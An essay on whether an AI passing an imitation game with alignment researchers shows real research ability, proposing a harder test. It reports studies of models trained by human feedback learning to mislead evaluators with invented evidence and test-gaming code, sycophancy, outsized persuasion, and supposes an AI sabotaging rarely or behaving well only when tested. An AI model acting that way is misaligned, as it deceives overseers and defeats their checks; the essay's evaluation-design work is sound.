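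Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty with this kind of inference, because researchers can't directly measure whether an AI's good performance carries over to a task if they can't tell good work on that task from bad. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was more pessimistic, arguing that people can ultimately judge work on making AI more capable by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on their own faulty judgement to assess alignment. The commenter thought this might make alignment research inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put in.

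Trusting an AI's research because it passed an imitation game requires the same leap from something people can evaluate to something they can't. The leap is especially risky if developers trained the AI to produce research that human reviewers approve of. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes left after such training would mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. Judges with the same blind spots wouldn't notice them during the game either.

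### When the argument is the work

Collins could talk about gravitational-wave detectors without being able to build one. What he would lack in a field where the work consists of argument is much less clear. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise very capable AIs by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge. If an AI had been the first to suggest this, and had done so during an imitation game, it would have contributed to alignment research during the test itself, and nobody would have to guess whether it could also do the work elsewhere.

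A good new idea offered in conversation would be evidence of research ability, even if the judge had recognised the AI from its first sentence. This is the strongest reason to treat good conversation as research ability. But an AI can pass without a new idea, because it only has to sound like a colleague, and colleagues can talk for hours without saying anything new. Most of what a researcher might say about whether debate would work is a version of what others have already said. An AI that had read all the forum posts on the subject could discuss it very well without ever having an idea of its own.

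Judges may also struggle to tell whether an idea is new, since the AI has read far more than they have. An argument that surprises them could come from a ten-year-old comment. They can search for earlier sources after the game, but may miss the comment if the AI has reworded the idea.

A judge would have to decide whether an argument is any good, which takes time. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against positions on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, to test how closely models' ratings of the arguments match those of human experts. To find out how far experts agree, four to six people separately rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them, or roughly nine minutes per argument. A judge in a live game would probably have less time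 for each reply.

The index also tests decision theory and whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think two claims are more likely to be true together than either is alone. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Guessing would score 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the practical maximum is about 91, because human ratings are noisy. Models are therefore fairly good at judging arguments, and their scores have risen steadily since late 2024. The index doesn't yet measure how well they produce arguments, which is what would count as doing the work.

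A model can also become a better judge without getting much better at recognising excellent arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that extra training helped a model rate critiques, mostly by helping it spot poor ones. A referee who can do this saves everybody time, but it is a more modest ability than working out which of two clever people is right.

Even a good new argument may be only the start of a long project. A researcher might propose a definition of honesty for AI systems, find a case it gets wrong, spend two months trying to repair it and then give up. After an hour of conversation, judges would have little idea whether an AI would also give up on a bad definition or keep producing clever defences of it.

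Success on short tests doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A game is even less able to test whether an AI could manage a project. A pass would be good evidence that the AI could follow specialists' arguments, as a manager has to. But a manager also has to notice, months into an experiment, that it is making no progress, and persuade the person running it to stop.

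### Judging proposals

Researchers often have to choose between projects before anyone has results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models make the same choices as experienced AI safety researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for experiments and asked the researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

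Baig and colleagues estimate that before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for opinions that people held strongly after discussion. Baig and colleagues then also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which model judges proposals best.

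Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, even though a proposal can do exactly what the question asks and still not be worth pursuing.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. The commenter estimated that the human researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might change the results for both.

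*TASTE* doesn't establish that AI can do research but has no taste, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. Si and colleagues found that researchers' scores for written ideas were a poor guide to how the finished projects turned out, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could sometimes be right. Chen's agents and the models in *TasteVal* also got feedback from experiments, while a model in *TASTE* had to predict what a group of people would prefer.

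This makes *TASTE* a better test of interactional expertise than of research ability. Someone who had spent years talking to safety researchers ought to know which proposals they would take seriously, much as Collins, who could not do gravitational-wave physics himself, once knew which papers the physicists ignored. On this evidence, AI systems, unlike Collins, can do some of the field's practical work but lack part of the judgement that its members share.

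An AI might still pass an imitation game with these gaps. If researchers' first opinions of proposals agree only 53% of the time, a judge can't expose an AI just because it prefers the wrong one, since a human colleague would disagree nearly as often. Varied groups are easier to imitate, and alignment researchers seem to vary a lot in how they judge proposals. The AI would have to give sensible reasons for its choice, even if the choice was poor.

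### Jobs for a fluent AI

If an AI passed a long imitation game with alignment researchers, that alone would be good reason to use it for the few jobs that are very similar to the game.

A pass would most obviously be evidence that the AI can explain alignment research. Expert judges would have spent hours asking it about experiments and arguments, and its answers would have sounded right to them. A government official who wanted to understand why researchers worry about scheming could learn a lot from it. But the official would need to ask different sorts of questions, so the AI would also have to be good at explaining things to beginners.

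An AI that passed could also translate between groups of alignment researchers. Some study the internal activity of models and others write mathematical theories of agents, and they may use the same word for different things. An AI fluent in both groups' language could tell the theorists what an experiment had measured, and tell the experimenters which part of a theory the experiment was relevant to. It would need to pass with judges from each group, since an AI that convinced only the theorists might be talking nonsense about experiments.

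A pass would be partial evidence that an AI could review alignment research. Collins and Evans think that referees rely on interactional expertise, although their critics dispute this. A fluent AI could help an author before they shared a proposal by pointing out that it lacks an obvious comparison, uses a test that researchers have stopped trusting, or repeats an old idea. But the AI might miss a mistake that can only be found by running the code, and a pass would not show whether it could do that.

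The hardest case for such a reviewer would be one where the whole field is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 eventually made physicists give up the idea. In 1880 an AI could have passed as a physicist by talking confidently about the aether, and it might well have failed if it had insisted that the aether didn't exist.

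An imitation game rewards an AI for sharing its judges' beliefs, whether or not they are true. Interactional expertise would make the AI a good guide to what alignment researchers think and why. To show that it could also find their mistakes, it would need to produce a result or argument that changed their minds and held up afterwards.

Laboratories would also have to be careful about all using the same AI as a reviewer. Human referees disagree nearly half the time, which is frustrating, but it means that when one rejects a good idea, the next may accept it. Copies of the same AI could all reject the same good idea, or all approve the same flawed safety argument.

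## Who could judge the game, and what test would show more?

An imitation game needs judges whose own expertise isn't in dispute. Suitable plumbers are easy to find, because anyone can check whether their repairs stop leaks. Gravitational-wave physicists would have been harder to choose in 1972, when Collins first interviewed them and the argument over Joseph Weber's claimed detections was at its peak. Real physicists would have wanted opposite answers to the question of whether anybody had detected a gravitational wave, depending on whether they believed Weber.

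Alignment research today is more like gravitational-wave physics in 1972 than in 2015. Researchers can agree that a method lowered a model's score on a test of deception, but not on what would show that a far more capable system was safe, and some think their colleagues' whole approach is a dead end. Organisers would probably pick judges by reputation, choosing people with well-known papers or jobs at leading companies. Passing would show that an AI resembles those people, including in any mistakes they share.

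A failure would be just as ambiguous. Collins marked the physicists' correct answers about gravity gradients as wrong because he had not kept up with the field. An alignment researcher might also mark a correct answer as wrong because it comes from a school of thought they have never taken seriously, or because it is ahead of the field. Human researchers with unusual views would probably fail some games for the same reason.

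The judges also lose information they normally rely on. In September 2015, two weeks after the first detection, a physicist told Collins that the team would have to work out whether a certain idea was credible. He expected a struggle, because the idea's supporter was clever and self-confident and people respected him too much to brush him off. In an imitation game the judges don't know who is speaking, so they have only the argument. This is fairer to outsiders, but researchers don't usually decide what to take seriously this way, and they may not be very good at it.

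### Training that rewards convincing answers

Even a judge with the right opinions can be wrong about a particular answer. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can get a higher score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

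*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small models. One answered questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

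After the training, evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. They got 58.5% of all their verdicts wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

Although nobody had told either model to mislead anyone, the model that answered questions had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The other model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed simple tests but failed on more difficult cases. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it only for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

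These models were tiny by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry. An alignment researcher could spend much longer on an answer. But the evaluators' questions had an answer key, written by people who had read the passage without a time limit, and no such key exists for checking a new argument about AI safety.

Later models have had related problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". The book explains that human ratings can reward a model too much for being supportive or confident and too little for being accurate. An alignment researcher may well have a favourite theory, which a sycophantic model could praise whether or not it is sound.

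Judges often test a respondent by disagreeing with it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model gives up its answer after a challenge, an observer can't tell whether it has recognised a mistake or merely given in. A judge can distinguish the two by challenging right answers as often as wrong ones. An AI that abandons 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones is probably correcting itself, whereas one that abandons 80% of both is just agreeing with the judge.

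### Arguing with debate champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Each persuader discussed a British political issue by text with a member of the public, usually for about 15 minutes.

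The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have said in their place, made no significant difference.

The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as much as a debater and take as long to reply. Normally it sent almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. Under these limits it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. People who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

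The people in these experiments were paid survey participants, not specialists, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Specialists should be harder to fool about their own field. The experiments offer only slight support for this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures can't show how much expertise would help, because an alignment researcher knows far more about alignment than a well-informed voter knows about most policies. Still, any judge would struggle to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

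Some evidence suggests that false claims are harder to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, judges might do better if a second AI argued against the first. The researchers leave open whether this would hold for much more capable systems.

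### What the forums did

Alignment researchers already have some practice with fluent AI writing because people have been posting it on their forums. By late March 2025, LessWrong barred new users from including AI-written text in their first submissions. Established users could use AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. An AI agent could post without a human partner if it had information that was not widely known and had good reason to think that publishing it would greatly improve humanity's future.

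In 2026, LessWrong began requiring authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and automatically rejecting posts if a detector found too much of it elsewhere. The moderators' main reason was that readers treat a post as testimony, expecting the author to believe its claims and be able to explain why. One moderator partly disagreed and cared more that an author implicitly vouches for every statement as worth reading. Another said that even users with good reputations too often failed to notice when AI-edited text no longer matched what they meant.

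The *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) describes posts that look worth reading but contain no ideas, or only a few bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. The forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The forum has therefore labelled posts automatically since July 2026. SocArXiv, a website for social-science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, as its director explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* (Cohen, 2026).

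Authors can be fooled too. The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made a major discovery with an AI's help, and that far more people have been fooled than have discovered anything.

Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty using the LessWrong corpus*, gives some idea of the scale. Ruby ran LessWrong's detector, Pangram, on samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users for each year. The shares it flagged as AI were:

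| Year | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16% | 3% |
| 2026 | 74% | 6% |

The detector flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020, when nobody could have used a modern chatbot, so false alarms must be rare, at least for older writing. The test doesn't show how much AI writing the detector misses.

The detector also measures wording, not who did the thinking. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose, and edits the result. He worried that LessWrong would make him label several widely read posts as AI writing, but the detector gave all four of his examples a score of zero and the moderators were happy with them. A person could also put an AI's bad idea into their own words and pass.

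The forums' experience is weak evidence about what AI can do in research, because many of the flagged posts may have started with people who had little to say. But it does show that moderators who read such posts every day stopped relying on good prose and began to ask where a post came from and whether a person would vouch for it.

It may also have made alignment researchers suspicious, which would affect their verdicts in an imitation game. Arsal and colleagues measured this separately from skill. In its textbook form, a judge's bias is:

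c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The bias c is negative when a judge leans towards belief and positive when the judge leans towards suspicion. A trusting judge might accept 84% of researchers' answers (H) and 50% of an AI's (F), while a suspicious judge accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, so they are equally good at telling the answers apart. But their biases are −0.5 and 0.5, and the AI fools the trusting judge about three times as often. An AI could therefore start to fail only because reading many bad posts had made its judges more suspicious.

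### Knowing what a researcher would say

Suppose a judge asks the AI what it would do if it discovered a serious flaw in its own training. The AI would probably say it would report the flaw, because an alignment researcher would say that. The answer is evidence of how well the AI knows alignment researchers, but not of whether it would report the flaw.

An AI that would report the flaw and an AI that would hide it could both give the right answer, just as a crooked accountant has to know what an honest one would say. If the two AIs are equally fluent, they will pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1 however long the game lasts, so a pass isn't evidence of good or bad motives.

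Motive matters more in alignment research than in most jobs an AI might do, because the AI would help decide how people train and check other AIs, perhaps including its own successors. A system with its own aims could do this work badly in ways that reviewers wouldn't notice. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that such a system might persuade the people who audit it.

An AI can also mislead people without any hidden plan, as Wen's models did. Wen and colleagues tried to catch them with a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on Wen's models. So a method that catches deliberately planted deception may miss misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training.

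### A harder test

Organisers could fix many of these weaknesses, though not the one about motive, by changing who plays, what the judges can ask and what happens after the game.

The organisers would first add other kinds of respondents to the AI and the active alignment researchers. They would include grant-makers who fund the field and journalists who cover it, who may talk about alignment fluently without doing any research. They would also include machine-learning researchers from outside alignment, who can run experiments but haven't followed the field's arguments. Collins's second game used astronomers and social scientists in a similar way. The comparison would show how often people who can't do alignment research pass as people who can, which an ordinary game doesn't measure. Some of the alignment researchers should hold unpopular views, so that the organisers can see how often a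 real researcher fails for being unusual. Everyone should get a bonus for good answers, so that the researchers make an effort.

The judges should come from several schools of alignment research, such as those that study models' internal activity, test models' behaviour, or develop mathematical theories of agents. The organisers would report each school's verdicts separately. If all the schools accept the AI, it is probably not just copying one group's habits. If only one school rejects it, the organisers can look at the answers that caused the disagreement before deciding who was wrong.

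An editor would then rewrite all the answers in one plain style, cut them to the same maximum length, and send them after the same delay. This would hide most of the clues that identify a chatbot and remove the advantage in speed and volume that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Since editing can change the meaning, each respondent should approve the edited answer. The organisers should tell the AI to answer as well as it can and not to imitate a typical researcher. Otherwise it might hold back its best ideas to blend in.

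The judges should be free to set problems, including the mathematical ones that Collins's organisers banned. They could ask for a short program, or provide data from a failed experiment and ask why it failed. Arsal and colleagues note that some judges ask harder and more revealing questions than others. To keep the test fair, every respondent would answer the main questions from every judge, and each judge could then ask any follow-up questions they liked.

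Some questions should be about experiments that researchers have finished but not published. Respondents would predict the results, so they couldn't repeat what somebody had said online. They would also get write-ups of experiments, half of them with a planted error, such as test questions that had leaked into a model's training data. The other half would be sound, because otherwise a respondent could do well by complaining about everything. Suppose someone reports an error in 16 of 20 flawed write-ups and in 4 of 20 sound ones. Their sensitivity would be:

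d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.2) ≈ 1.7

The organisers know where they put the errors, so this score doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, for much the same reason that the detection method failed on Wen's models, so some should be real mistakes that researchers caught in their own drafts.

The judges would mark every answer for quality before guessing who wrote it. An AI could then get credit for excellent answers even if everybody recognised it. Judges should have hours rather than minutes and be able to look things up. They could also mark the answers again a few weeks later, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect on people's opinions had gone five to ten months later. Collins found that he marked harshly, so the organisers should compare each mark with that judge's average.

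Finally, each group of respondents would propose research projects, and independent teams would carry out a random selection without knowing who had proposed them, much as Si and colleagues arranged for their AI and human ideas. If the teams tested only the judges' favourites, nobody would learn whether the judges had rejected good projects. Respondents, including the AI, should also carry out some projects themselves, to show whether they can run experiments.

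This last stage would be expensive. The teams would need to test about 50 projects per group to tell a 40% success rate from a 15% one. With four groups, even small projects would cost more than half a million dollars in total at the prices Si and colleagues paid.

### Three ways it could turn out

The table gives invented results for the human respondents and for three possible AIs.

| Respondent | Judges take it for an alignment researcher | Sensitivity to errors (d′) | Proposed projects that succeed |
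|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 80% | 1.7 | 40% |
| Grant-makers and journalists | 70% | 0.4 | 15% |
| Outside machine-learning researchers | 35% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Fluent AI | 75% | 0.5 | 15% |
| Awkward AI | 30% | 1.8 | 40% |
| All-round AI | 80% | 1.8 | 40% |

Judges in an ordinary imitation game would accept the fluent AI almost as often as a real researcher. But they also accept 70% of the grant-makers and journalists, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.1. The AI's other scores are also close to those of the grant-makers and journalists. It has interactional expertise and little else, so a laboratory might use it to explain research but shouldn't let it design experiments.

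If the judges marked the fluent AI's proposals as highly as the researchers', the organisers would also learn that these judges can't recognise a promising project from a description, and that other people should be careful about relying on their marks.

The awkward AI finds errors and proposes successful projects as well as the researchers do, but it would fail an ordinary game, and its developers might conclude that it was useless. It may not know which papers the researchers ignore, or it may reason in a way they find strange. The outside machine-learning researchers have a milder version of the same problem. A laboratory would be foolish to reject the awkward AI for sounding wrong, but people would need to check its work carefully because they would have trouble following its reasoning.

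The all-round AI has given good evidence that it can do the kinds of alignment research in the test. Almost all of this evidence comes from the errors and the projects. The awkward AI did equally well on those, so the all-round AI's success in conversation mainly shows that colleagues would find it easier to work with. That is still useful, because others can check a result more easily when a researcher explains it clearly.

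Real results would be more mixed. The theorists might accept an AI that the experimenters rejected, or the AI might find every statistical error but miss every bad assumption. The organisers should then report which tasks it can do rather than average everything into a single pass or fail.

### What the test would leave open

The follow-up works only if people can recognise a successful project, which they often can't in conceptual research. Judges from several schools would improve the arguments about such work, but they couldn't settle those arguments and wouldn't notice a mistake that every school makes.

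Short projects also provide little evidence about whether an AI could direct a research programme for years. A longer follow-up would help, but developers release new models so often that they might replace the AI before the results came in. The organisers would then have to decide how far evidence about the old model applied to the new one, which might have been trained differently.

The test also couldn't rule out rare sabotage. Suppose an AI would spoil one project in 500. The chance that it would spoil none of the 50 projects in the follow-up is:

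(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

This assumes the AI chooses at random. If it could tell when people were testing it, it could behave well in all 50 projects and wait for one that mattered.
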